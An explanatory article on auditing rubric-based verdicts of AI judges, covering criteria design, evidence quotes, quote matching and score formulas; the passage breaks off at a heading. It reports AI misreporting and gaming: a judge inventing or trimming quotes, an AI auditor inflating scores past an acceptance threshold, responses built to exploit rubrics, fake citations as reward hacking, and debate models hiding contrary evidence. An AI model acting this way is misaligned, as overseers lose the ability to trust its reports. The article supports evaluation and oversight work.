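# Auditing the criterion-by-criterion verdicts of AI judges

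## What a criterion-level verdict is and what it means to audit one

An AI judge is a language model that reads a piece of work along with grading instructions and returns a grade. It may grade a student's essay, a computer program, an answer to a medical question or the output of another AI model. Researchers and developers use AI judges where no answer key exists and a script cannot do the grading, such as when checking whether a reply to a worried patient covers what it should.

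That grade comes in one of two forms. A holistic score is a single overall grade with no separate decisions behind it. In a typical example, *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, instructs the judge to read a whole conversation and give one number, up to 5, for brevity, informativeness, clarity, length and tone together. The judge has to give a 4 if the conversation is too short to assess, so a reader who sees only the 4 cannot tell a good conversation from one that offered too little to grade.

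The other form starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that the judge uses to grade the work. For each criterion the judge returns a criterion-level verdict, usually "met" or "not met". The verdict is easier to check if the judge also gives an evidence quote, which is the passage it cites, and an explanation, which is its written reason why that passage supports the verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and gets back "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with one or two sentences that cite evidence.

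Other systems show the judge the whole rubric at once and still collect one verdict per criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls this mode "holistic", although the judge gives a set of verdicts rather than a single grade. The paper favors separate calls because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for others.

The total follows from the verdicts by simple arithmetic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give each criterion *k* a weight *w*ₖ and let *z*ₖ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if it does not. Then:

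total = Σ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ ÷ Σ max(*w*ₖ, 0)

The denominator counts only positive weights, because some rubrics give negative weights to criteria that describe faults. When all weights are equal and positive, the total is the share of criteria met. In the same formalism, each verdict is a random draw, so a judge may decide the same criterion differently on a second run.

### From holistic scores to rubrics

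*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI researchers adopted rubrics from education. By its account, evaluation up to 2023 relied on holistic judgments and simple preference signals, which could rank outputs but gave little insight into why one failed. Early grading schemes such as G-Eval and MT-Bench then began to spell out what a judge should look for. Over the next two years, developers used explicit criteria to steer models on open-ended tasks and to grade steps of reasoning as well as final answers. By 2025 and 2026, they were using verdicts on such criteria directly as training rewards, and the newest systems write and revise their own rubrics.

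The survey sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Chen and colleagues regard holistic rubrics as a precursor to rubric grading proper. They criticize them for hiding the rationale for a judgment, letting judges respond to cues unrelated to quality, and producing only a number, which nobody can use to improve the work. Malaquias (2026) adds in *Prosa* that giving a single score requires a strong judge, because the model has to weigh many things at once.

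Holistic grading still has some advantages. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges on the work of AI research agents, found fine-grained judging better at catching local failures, such as omitted evidence, and holistic judging better at catching failures visible only across the whole, such as drifting off topic. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that judges that listed an answer's claims and checked them one by one often missed what the answer left out. On the dataset where omissions mattered most, a judge that instead listed the contents of a reference answer and looked for each item caught them better than the holistic judge did. A rubric resembles this second procedure because it lists in advance what the work should contain, though it can still miss anything its writers forgot to include.

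### Why anyone should check

Judges produce more verdicts than any team could read. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,586 verdicts just to compare three AI research assistants on 65 questions with two judges. They also trained a small model for 50 steps with a judge's scores as the reward, and the judging cost about $12. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt, which implies roughly 95,000 verdicts over the whole run.

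In this kind of training, the algorithm compares several answers to the same question and pushes the model toward those with higher totals, so the model can learn a judge's systematic mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues found that better judgments did not always lead to better models. Choices between finished systems can also depend on the judge. In the comparison of research assistants, the gap between the top two was statistically significant under one judge but not under the other. A company that based a release decision on such scores would take on that uncertainty, possibly without knowing it.

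### A worked example

The following case is invented, and its medical content serves only to illustrate grading. A patient who takes lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, has a strained back and asks an AI assistant whether ibuprofen is safe. The assistant answers:

> It is better to avoid ibuprofen if you can, because it can raise your blood pressure and make lisinopril work less well. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a strained back, as long as you don't take more than the packet says. It is best to try to keep moving, because long rest in bed tends to slow recovery. Most strains settle within a few weeks. If you have numbness around your bottom or trouble passing urine, you should go to an emergency department straight away. A heat pack can also ease the pain.

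The judge first grades this answer as a whole and gives it 7 out of 10. It then grades the same answer against eight equally weighted criteria. Each criterion calls for a yes or no, measures one thing, overlaps with no other and fits the particular case, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires of rubrics for medical answers.

| | Criterion | Judge's verdict | Correct verdict |
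|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | met | met |
| C2 | Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen | met | not met |
| C3 | Names another painkiller the patient could take | met | met |
| C4 | Tells the patient to stay within the dose on the packet | met | met |
| C5 | Warns that ibuprofen taken with lisinopril can harm the kidneys | met | not met |
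| C6 | Advises the patient to keep moving | met | met |
| C7 | Names a symptom that calls for emergency care | not met | met |
| C8 | Asks about the patient's other medicines or illnesses | not met | not met |
| | Total | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Three entries are faulty:

| Entry | Evidence quote | Judge's explanation | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, "met" | "Check with your pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen." | The answer directs the patient to professional advice before use. | The judge invented the quote. No such sentence appears in the answer. |
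| C5, "met" | "it can also make lisinopril work less well" | The answer warns of a harmful interaction between the two medicines. | The quote is real, but it concerns how well lisinopril works and does not mention the kidneys. |
| C7, "not met" | none | The answer offers self-care advice but no guidance on when to seek urgent help. | The judge overlooked the passage on numbness and trouble passing urine. |

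C2 and C5 are false "met" verdicts (the answer fails those criteria), and C7 is a false "not met" verdict (the answer satisfies it). These errors partly cancel, so the total is off by only one criterion, at 0.75 instead of 0.625. One more false "not met", say on C6, would have made the total correct with half the verdicts wrong. The holistic score of 0.7 lies between the two totals and doesn't reveal any of these errors.

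Reviewers are most likely to disagree about C5. A judge (or a nurse) who knows that the combination can strain the kidneys may read the warning into a sentence that does not contain it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations behind clinical claims, instructs its checker to look for support only in the quote and not to use outside knowledge. The C5 quote fails under that rule, even if the medical claim is correct.

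### What auditing a verdict means

The EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces a standard definition in its online glossary entry *Audit*, which describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and determining how far something meets the audit criteria. The auditors must not be responsible for the thing they examine. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) also lists independence and an evidence-based approach among the principles of auditing.

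The definition of an audit applies even to a single verdict. The judge uses the rubric's criteria to assess what the work contains, and the auditor uses audit criteria to assess whether the verdict is sound. For a "met" verdict to be sound, the quote must occur in the work and support the criterion, the explanation must connect the two, and nothing elsewhere in the work may overturn the result. A "not met" verdict usually means that the judge failed to find something, so the auditor has to search the work for it. The auditor therefore needs a grading record that contains the work, the versions of the rubric and judge, every verdict, quote and explanation, and the total score.

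Grading the work a second time is a weaker check, because two graders can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on whether answers to patients left out something important. When both found an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. A count of matching verdicts would include one case where the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that might drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was the lack of any mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

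An audit of verdicts does not test whether each criterion belongs in the rubric, so a verdict can be correct on a criterion that should not be there. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to mean rigorous verification by outsiders of AI developers' safety and security claims, with access to non-public information and attention to the company as a whole. When AI-graded test results support such claims, verifying the claims depends partly on whether the individual verdicts are sound.

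### The case for itemized verdicts

The case for itemizing verdicts rests on three claims that experiments could refute. One is that itemizing makes errors visible. A reader with the answer open can see that the sentence quoted for C2 is missing from it, but can't locate the mistake in a score of 7 out of 10. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate verdicts let researchers measure agreement on each criterion and identify the unreliable criteria. A fair test would give some reviewers the holistic score and others the itemized record for the same work, then compare how often each group notices a wrong grade.

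Itemizing should also make checking faster, though the example suggests that the time saved varies by verdict. A text search exposes C2 in seconds. Checking C5 requires comparing one quote with one criterion. For C7, the reviewer has to reread the answer because the record doesn't point to a passage. If the answer is under a hundred words, checking eight verdicts may well take longer than grading it afresh; for a long report, checking could be faster. The figure to measure is reviewer time per error found, plus the cost of producing the extra verdicts.

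The remaining claim is that people can dispute an itemized grade one verdict at a time. Someone who objects can name C7, quote the overlooked passage and leave the other seven verdicts alone. Rao and Callison-Burch consider explanations for each criterion suitable to share with the people being evaluated. But people appeal the verdicts that hurt them. If the assistant's developer successfully contests C7 and nobody checks C2 or C5, the total rises from six to seven, though the correct total is five. A test of this claim therefore has to measure whether appeals make grades more accurate, as well as whether they succeed.

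### The case against

The more verdicts a judge gives, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about one record in three contains at least one error. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and Chen and colleagues report that each added criterion creates new ways for criteria to interfere with one another. A defender of rubrics can reply that a holistic score may rest on the same misreadings without showing them. The question is whether totals built from verdicts are closer to careful human grades than holistic scores are. DeLucia and colleagues found that finer rubrics led judges to flag more answers as incomplete but didn't help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

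A second objection is that the judge may invent its explanation after reaching the verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose framework requires an explanation for every verdict, describe such explanations as after-the-fact rationalizations. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and often ruled against counterevidence they had just written down. Zhang and colleagues had judges give the verdict either before or after the explanation, then used a separate model to check whether the two fitted together. In seven of eight settings, they fitted better when the verdict came first, although the written explanation could not have produced the verdict in that order. An auditor who tests only whether the explanation supports the verdict could therefore be most reassured in those cases.

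Finally, a neatly structured report may lead reviewers to trust it more than they should. The C2 entry is among the most convincing in the example. It gives an apt sentence in quotation marks and a plain reason, so a reviewer who never opens the answer has no cause to doubt it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a clean score between 0 and 1 can cause overconfidence by hiding uncertainty and systematic error. Brundage and colleagues have a similar fear about audits of whole companies, which could turn into a "checkbox exercise". If the objection holds, an itemized report could leave reviewers worse off than a bare 7 out of 10, which at least does not look as though someone has checked it. To find out, researchers have to count the wrong grades that reviewers accept in each format, including any they would have questioned if they had seen only the number.

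## Designing a grading record that can be checked

A reviewer can test a verdict only against what the grading record contains. The people who write the rubric and the judge's prompt decide most of its contents before grading starts, so their choices determine whether a reviewer can later prove a verdict wrong or can only disagree with it.

### Criteria that a reviewer can test

A criterion should cover one behavior. Suppose the rubric for the lisinopril answer had merged C3 and C4 into "names another painkiller and tells the patient to stay within the dose on the packet". An answer that names paracetamol but leaves out the dose would satisfy half of this criterion. Two careful judges could return different verdicts, and either could cite a genuine quote. Splitting the criterion removes the ambiguity but adds one more verdict to produce and check.

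*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) turns this requirement and four others into pass-or-fail tests. The tests are whether a criterion measures a single behavior, contains no contradictory rules, can be decided from the material supplied, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has clear limits on what it covers. Three AI models vote on each test and the majority decides. In the rubric sets the paper compares, the average number of tests passed per criterion ranged from 2.12 to 4.45. Passing more tests does not guarantee a more useful rubric. Judges correctly predicted human preferences in 68.2% of pairs when using the set with the lowest average, compared with 65.0% when using one of the paper's own sets, which averaged 4.21.

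For auditing, the most important test of a criterion is whether a judge can decide it from the supplied material. Roy and colleagues describe a judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" replies. It may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. A sharper criterion, such as "states the return window in the policy", helps only if the judge is given the policy. In the paper's main text, the material includes such context, but the protocol in the appendix allows only the prompt and the response. The broader version of the test suits grading against a source, provided the record stores the source as the judge saw it. C5 passes even the narrow version, because anyone can read the answer and see whether it warns about the kidneys. "Gives correct advice about drug interactions" would fail, because the judge would have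 to rely on medical knowledge that the record does not contain.

Precise criteria can also be easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model scored the responses, and a third decided whether the high-scoring ones were exploits. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time against the paper's original criteria and 29.7% against the most resistant rubric set. Judges agreed less on that resistant set, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that a criterion is hard to game. Rewriting the original criteria, for instance by adding clauses on what not to reward, cut the success rate to 36.0% and barely changed agreement. These rates are approximate because a majority of three human annotators agreed with the third model in 72.7% of the cases it called exploits.

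### Verdicts a judge may give

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest kind to refute, because a single passage can show that it is wrong. Graded verdicts record finer distinctions, but each extra level adds a boundary to argue over. RULERS, the grading protocol in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. On that scale, the judge could have given C5 a 1 because the answer mentions an interaction between the two medicines. A reviewer would struggle to prove the 1 wrong unless the rubric defined partial presence for this criterion.

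Rao and Callison-Burch offer some evidence on the choice between yes-or-no and graded verdicts. They had a judge grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria and compared its verdicts with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time, which means many of its errors were small. They warn against ranking the formats on these results, because the single yes-or-no criterion may have been easy. Graded verdicts are probably worth using only where the levels lead to different decisions and the rubric describes each level.

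The judge should also be able to answer "cannot assess". If half of a report is missing from the file, a judge forced to choose between "met" and "not met" has to guess, and the record then presents that guess as a finding. The judge should use "cannot assess" only when material is missing. A complete answer with no kidney warning fails C5 and should be marked "not met".

Designers must also decide how an abstention affects the total. Rao and Callison-Burch provide four settings (skip, zero, partial and fail) and use skip by default in their benchmark runs. Suppose the judge had answered "cannot assess" for C5 and kept its other seven verdicts, five of which were "met". Skipping the criterion gives 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. Counting it as zero gives 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63, and half credit gives 0.69. Skipping therefore gives a higher total than a verdict of "not met" would, and a model trained on these totals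 could learn to write answers that are hard to assess. The setting belongs in the record along with the verdict.

### Evidence types and fixed versions

A quotation suits some criteria better than others. One sentence can show that an essay states a position, but no single sentence can show that its argument flows. RULERS therefore assigns each criterion one of four evidence types before grading begins:

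| Evidence type | Typical criterion | What the judge supplies | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | A claim, an example or a grammar error | A quote from one sentence | The quote occurs in that sentence |
| Span | Coherence or development of an argument | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quote | The passage occurs in that paragraph |
| Global diagnostic | Tone or overall flow | A short statement with supporting passages | The supporting passages occur where the judge says |
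| Weakly groundable | A subjective impression | A verdict with lower confidence, or a request for human review | No ordinary quote check |

None of these types suits a "not met" verdict such as C7, where the judge has found nothing to quote. The judge could instead cite the passage that comes closest to meeting the criterion, which would at least give the reviewer a place to start.

The record also has to identify the exact rubric, judge and prompt, because a change to any of them can change verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch graded chemistry exam answers twice, the second time with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy across the 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right ones became wrong, although random variation between runs may explain some of the changes. In their other test, which scored research assistants, changing the judge had a larger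 effect. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, on the same questions and criteria.

Fixing the versions does not guarantee identical verdicts on a second run, so the record has to include the original output. Rao and Callison-Burch store a random seed that reproduces choices made by their own software, such as the order of the options, but the seed does not control the language model.

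### How RULERS grades an essay

RULERS first has a language model compile a human rubric into a fixed bundle. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays, the rubric is an official form on which raters give one overall score from 1 to 6. The bundle divides this form into four traits (claim, evidence, organization and language) and 20 checklist items, with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The program stores the bundle with a hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits them, and uses the same bundle for every essay in the task.

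Freezing the bundle matters because compiling the same rubric again can produce a different checklist. Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times. For a rubric on summaries, the number of items that called for a local quote averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A person should read the bundle before locking it, because a hash can show that everyone faced the same checklist but not whether the checklist is good.

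To grade an essay, the program numbers its sentences and paragraphs and gives them to the judge with the bundle. The judge returns a 0, 1 or 2 for each item and cites evidence by location, and the program tests each citation against the rule for its type. If a trait has *n* items with decisions *d*ⱼ, its share of the available points is:

μ = Σ *d*ⱼ ÷ 2*n*

Five items with decisions 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 total 6 out of a possible 10, so μ = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The program maps this share onto the trait's scale and rounds the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait scores 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

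The last step corrects for judges that are harsher or more lenient than people. The program fits a regression on 200 human-scored essays to predict the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals. It then adjusts the predictions so that their distribution matches that of the human scores. The mapping then stays fixed for all new essays.

Hong and colleagues measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes a gap between two scores in proportion to its square. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.708 on the essays. Asking the same model for a holistic score reached 0.458, or 0.541 after calibration on the same 200 essays. Itemizing alone may not explain RULERS's lead, since a rival checklist method without quote checks reached only 0.546 after calibration, hardly better than the calibrated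 holistic score. The comparison also favors RULERS because its calibration on the essays used their length and the judge's confidence as well as the trait scores, while the rival methods' calibration used only their final scores. On summaries the calibrated holistic score came much closer, at 0.366 against 0.398 for RULERS, with standard errors of about 0.03. All four judges in the study are GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the gaps may differ for current models.

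### What a passing quote leaves open

Hong and colleagues define auditability as the share of returned evidence items that satisfy their verification rules:

auditability = evidence items that pass ÷ evidence items returned

Suppose that each of the six "met" verdicts on the lisinopril answer cites one quote, which must match the answer exactly. The quote for C2 fails because the judge invented it. The quote for C5 fails at first because the words "it can also" are not in the answer, but it passes once the judge trims it to "make lisinopril work less well". Auditability is then five out of six, or 83%. This check detects the invented quote and the wording error, but it misses the false "met" on C5, because the trimmed quote is genuine even though it doesn't mention kidneys. C7 has no quote, so it is not included in the calculation.

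The same thing happens in the paper's example, the only case for which it gives a measured share. A student wrote to persuade people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a program that took volunteers overseas after the Second World War. All eight evidence items passed. One of them, "people should join the Seagoing Cowboys program for a few different reasons", is cited for a 1 on the checklist item about ordering reasons in a coherent progression. That quote mentions reasons but doesn't show their order. The eight evidence items also have to cover 20 checklist decisions, because the prompt sets a number of quotes for each trait. A judge could therefore score 100% on auditability while leaving many decisions without evidence of their own.

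Requiring evidence might still improve the grades, if looking for a quote makes the judge read more carefully. To test this, Hong and colleagues removed the quotes and their checks but kept the checklist. Agreement with human scores on the essays fell from 0.708 to 0.683. This fall is smaller than the standard error of the second figure, about 0.04, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or with none. Agreement also fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on the other three datasets, which makes some benefit more plausible, though none of these falls is large compared with its uncertainty. The human scores are for whole texts, so the comparison cannot show whether quotes made the individual verdicts more accurate.

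On this evidence, the main reason to require quotes is that they give a reviewer something to test. They also increase the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed for grading. RULERS processed about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct holistic score, although its checklist accounts for part of the difference.

### Computing the total

A program should compute the total from the verdicts, because a total written by the judge may contradict them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for packaging research so that AI agents can use it, along with an AI auditor that reviews each package. The auditor lists the faults it finds and separately scores six qualities from 1 to 5. To test it, the researchers planted five faults in each of 23 packages. One of the five was a claim recommending an approach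 that was listed as a dead end in the package's own research log.

The auditor found this fault in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. The rubric prescribed a score of 1 or 2 on the corresponding quality for such a contradiction, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in those 22 cases. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded its overall mean up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold. Someone who read only the scores would have missed faults that the auditor had called critical. Liu and colleagues conclude that scores should follow mechanically from the list of findings.

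A formula also makes it easy to calculate how a correction changes the total. If a reviewer changes C5 to "not met", the total for the lisinopril answer falls from six to five out of eight. But a formula cannot correct for problems the judge misses. In the same test, the auditor missed 18 of 23 planted experiments that were listed as supporting a nonexistent claim, and a computed score would not have reflected them either. Liu and colleagues suggest leaving this check to a short script, which can find such broken references every time.

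The formula needs a version number like everything else, because its details affect grades. Rao and Callison-Burch don't let penalties push a total below 0, and they start a rubric with only penalties at 1 and subtract from there. Calibration makes the arithmetic harder to follow. The Seagoing Cowboys essay has an average trait score of 3.5 and a final score of 4, and the calculation also used its length, although no criterion in the official form rewards length. A student who disputes one verdict could not work out by hand how the grade would change if the dispute succeeded. Recording the uncalibrated total next to the calibrated one would at least show how much of the grade comes from the verdicts.

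### A record for C5

The record below combines fields from Autorubric and RULERS with entries for a human reviewer. It separates the program's check that the quote exists from the reviewer's check that the quote supports the verdict, because C5 passes the first check but fails the second. It also shows whether the judge wrote its evidence before its verdict, which affects how far to trust the explanation. The reviewer adds a correction without overwriting the original verdict. How long to keep the record and how to protect it from tampering are separate decisions. The version details are invented, like the rest of the case.

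| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graded work | Full text of the assistant's answer, with numbered sentences and a hash |
| Other material shown to the judge | The patient's question; no reference source |
| Rubric | Lisinopril rubric, version 2, with its hash |
| Criterion and weight | C5: Warns that ibuprofen taken with lisinopril can harm the kidneys; weight 1 |
| Permitted verdicts | Met, not met, cannot assess (skipped in the total) |
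| Evidence rule | Exact quote from one sentence; no outside knowledge |
| Judge | Example-judge, release of September 1, 2026, with its settings |
| Prompt | Version 4, with its hash; asks for evidence, then explanation, then verdict |
| Evidence quote | "make lisinopril work less well" (sentence 1) |
| Explanation | The answer warns of a harmful interaction between the two medicines. |
| Judge's verdict | Met |
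| Program's check | Pass: the quote occurs in sentence 1 |
| Reviewer's check | Fail: the quote concerns how well lisinopril works, and no other sentence mentions the kidneys |
| Corrected verdict | Not met; reviewer A, October 5, 2026 |
| Total | Formula version 1: 6 of 8 from the judge's verdicts, 5 of 8 after this correction |

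## Checking that the quoted evidence exists and supports the verdict

The program's check in the record for C5 is mechanical and takes little compute, because it only has to find the quoted words. The reviewer, whether a person or another model, has to decide what those words show and can also be wrong.

### Matching the quote to the work

A plain text search rejects genuine quotes over trivial differences, such as a line break or a curly apostrophe. A more practical procedure runs as follows:

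1. Normalize the quote and the work in the same way. Collapse repeated spaces and line breaks, and make quotation marks and hyphens uniform, but leave digits, decimal points and words alone.
2. Search the work for an exact match and, if there is one, record its position.
3. If there is none, find the closest passage and calculate how similar it is to the quote.
4. If the similarity reaches a stated threshold, compare the two word by word. Reject the quote if a number, a unit or a negation differs. Otherwise replace it with the work's own wording and keep both versions.
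5. If the quote fails, return it to the judge with an error message and allow a fixed number of retries.
6. If the retries run out, mark the verdict as having no valid evidence.

The search should cover only the graded text. Zhang and colleagues showed their judges a whole conversation and asked for a grade on the last reply. A judge could then quote the patient's question, and a search of the whole conversation would find the quote even though it isn't evidence about the reply. Quotes also need a minimum length, because the single word "ibuprofen" matches the lisinopril answer whatever the criterion is.

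karenina, a software package for testing language models, has a working version of this procedure. According to BioCypher's *Deep Judgment for Rubrics*, part of the package's documentation, the judge first extracts up to seven passages for each quality it is going to score. The program compares each passage with the response. If one fails, the judge sees the error and may try again, twice by default. Only then does the judge write its reasoning and give a score. The stored results include each passage, its similarity score and the number of retries. The feature is off by default, partly no doubt because of its cost, which is typically 10 to 15 extra model calls per question for a rubric with five such qualities.

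BioCypher's *Deep Judgment for Templates*, which covers a related feature for checking facts extracted from a response, gives the formula for similarity:

similarity = length of the longest unbroken match ÷ length of the quote

Both lengths are counted in characters after the program collapses repeated spaces. When the judge applies a rubric, the default threshold for a quote to pass is 0.80, though one example in the rubric documentation raises it to 0.90 for a safety check. BioCypher's *Deep Judgment* gives a looser default of 0.7 for the related feature.

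The table below applies the formula by hand to six quotes. The first five are supposed to come from the lisinopril answer, and the last from another invented answer, which reads "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 g".

| Judge's quote | Change from the original | Similarity | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check with your pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen." | Wholly invented (C2) | 10 ÷ 63 = 0.16 | None |
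| "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a strained back, as long as you do not take more than the packet says" | "don't" written out as "do not" | 76 ÷ 111 = 0.68 | None |
| "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a strained back, as long as you take more than the packet says" | "don't" dropped | 74 ÷ 104 = 0.71 | 0.7 |
| "it can also make lisinopril work less well" | "it can also" added (C5) | 31 ÷ 42 = 0.74 | 0.7 |
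| "Most strains settle within a few days" | "weeks" changed to "days" | 33 ÷ 37 = 0.89 | 0.80 |
| "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult is 8 g" | "4" changed to "8" | 54 ÷ 57 = 0.95 | 0.90 |

The invented quote fails by a wide margin, so even a loose threshold is good at catching outright fabrication. Thresholds are less reliable for altered quotes. Expanding "don't" to "do not" keeps the meaning the same, yet it scores lower than deleting "don't", which makes safe advice dangerous. The doubled dose passes every threshold. The formula gives higher scores to unbroken matching text, so a change near either end of a quote lowers the score only slightly, however much it alters the meaning. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one changed digit barely affects the score of a long enough quote. Step 4 therefore compares numbers, units and negations separately and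 puts the original wording back into the record.

Retries let a judge that has already settled on a verdict keep trimming a quote until something matches, as happened with C5. karenina reduces this risk by validating the passages before the judge gives its score. Any system should keep the rejected quotes in its record, since a verdict whose quote matched only on the third attempt deserves closer review.

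### How often quotes are false

There appears to be no good published figure for how often AI judges invent or alter the quotes they use to support their verdicts. The evidence from related tasks is about references and legal citations, which are harder to check than a quote from a text the auditor already has.

A program that checks evidence can wrongly pass it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a program looked up references cited by language models, and an AI judge reviewed some of its decisions. The researchers then labeled 150 citations by hand. When the judge had overruled the program and called a reference real, the judge was right in 43 of 45 cases. When the program had passed a reference that the judge did not review, the program was right in only 12 of 20. That last sample is small (the 95% interval for the program's accuracy is 39% to 78%), and a program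 that matches quotes against the full text should do much better. Still, a team that hand-checks only the quotes its program rejects would miss any that the program wrongly passes.

A team can test its matcher by altering real quotes and counting how many the matcher accepts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark built from legal briefs, uses a model to rewrite genuine quotations, keeping each between 0.7 and 1.3 times its original length so that length doesn't reveal the change. The benchmark inserts misrepresented content as a separate type of error. This separation is worth copying because a matcher should catch altered quotes but cannot detect misrepresentation.

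### Verified quotes in AI debates

A quote matcher is useful only if its result affects the verdict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that this does not happen by itself. In the study, two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a science fiction story. The judge, either a person or a third model, could not read the story and had to decide from the arguments and quotes. A program converted the quotes and the story to lower case, removed punctuation, and labeled each quote verified or unverified depending on whether it matched. These changes do little harm in fiction, but in a medical text, removing the decimal point could turn 2.5 mg into 25 mg and let a misquoted dose pass as verified.

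The researchers then tested whether the judge model used the labels. In debates on 150 questions, they changed the labels on one side's quotes from verified to unverified. With their early prompts, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they relabeled, so the judge was giving unverified quotes full weight. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the quote system more explicitly and advise the judge on using it. With the new prompt, accuracy stayed high when they relabeled the wrong side's quotes and fell when they relabeled the right side's, as expected if the judge discounts unverified quotes.

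Even so, Khan and colleagues report a bias in their judges, which sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite being told not to. The judges were 2023 models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and newer ones may follow the labels better. A grading system doesn't have to depend on that, because the program can withhold credit for any "met" verdict without a valid quote until someone has looked at it, instead of attaching a warning that a later reader, human or model, may ignore.

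In the debates, weaker debaters tended to use more fake quotes, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest, used mostly verified ones. This pattern may not carry over to grading, because a debater has an incentive to mislead that a judge normally lacks.

### What a genuine quote can fail to show

A quote can match the work exactly and still not justify the verdict. This can happen in four common ways, and each requires the checker to read something different.

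| Failure | Example | What the checker has to read |
|---|---|---|
| The quote is irrelevant | "make lisinopril work less well", cited for a warning about the kidneys (C5) | The quote and the criterion |
| The quote covers part of the criterion | "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice", cited for naming another painkiller and telling the patient to stay within the dose | Every part of the criterion |
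| The quote is out of context | "take more than the packet says", cited as advice to exceed the dose | The full sentence and those around it |
| Another passage contradicts the quote | "It is better to avoid ibuprofen", cited from an answer that later recommends two tablets at bedtime | The whole work |

A quotation can match the answer exactly and still not support the verdict, as in the example of lost context. The answer contains the six quoted words in order, so the similarity is 1, but the word before them is "don't". A judge could cite them as evidence that the answer meets a criterion with a negative weight, such as "encourages the patient to exceed the recommended dose", and the developer would lose points for good advice.

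Whether partial support is enough depends on how the rubric treats criteria with several parts. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to return "false" if any part was unmet, with one exception. When a criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", the response need not contain any of the listed items. Their prompt gives the example of a criterion about oral iron supplements causing "unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A response that mentions only cramps satisfies it. A checker that isn't given the exception would mark a "true" verdict here as wrong, so it needs the same rules for interpreting criteria as the judge.

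Contradictions are the hardest of the four to find, because nothing in the quote points to them. In one version of Khan and colleagues' experiment, a single model, the consultant, argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. Human judges could question the consultant but still could not read the story, and they chose the wrong answer in 22% of sessions. In 74% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided the ones that refuted it. A reviewer who reads only the quotes in a grading record similarly cannot tell whether contrary passages are missing because none exist or because the AI judge left them out.

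When two models argued against each other, human judges were wrong in only 12% of debates. This suggests having a second model look for contradictions by searching the work for the passage that is the strongest evidence against the verdict and quoting it. The matcher can check that quote too. This would not be foolproof, because in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, one cause was that the model arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotes poorly.

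### Asking a second model

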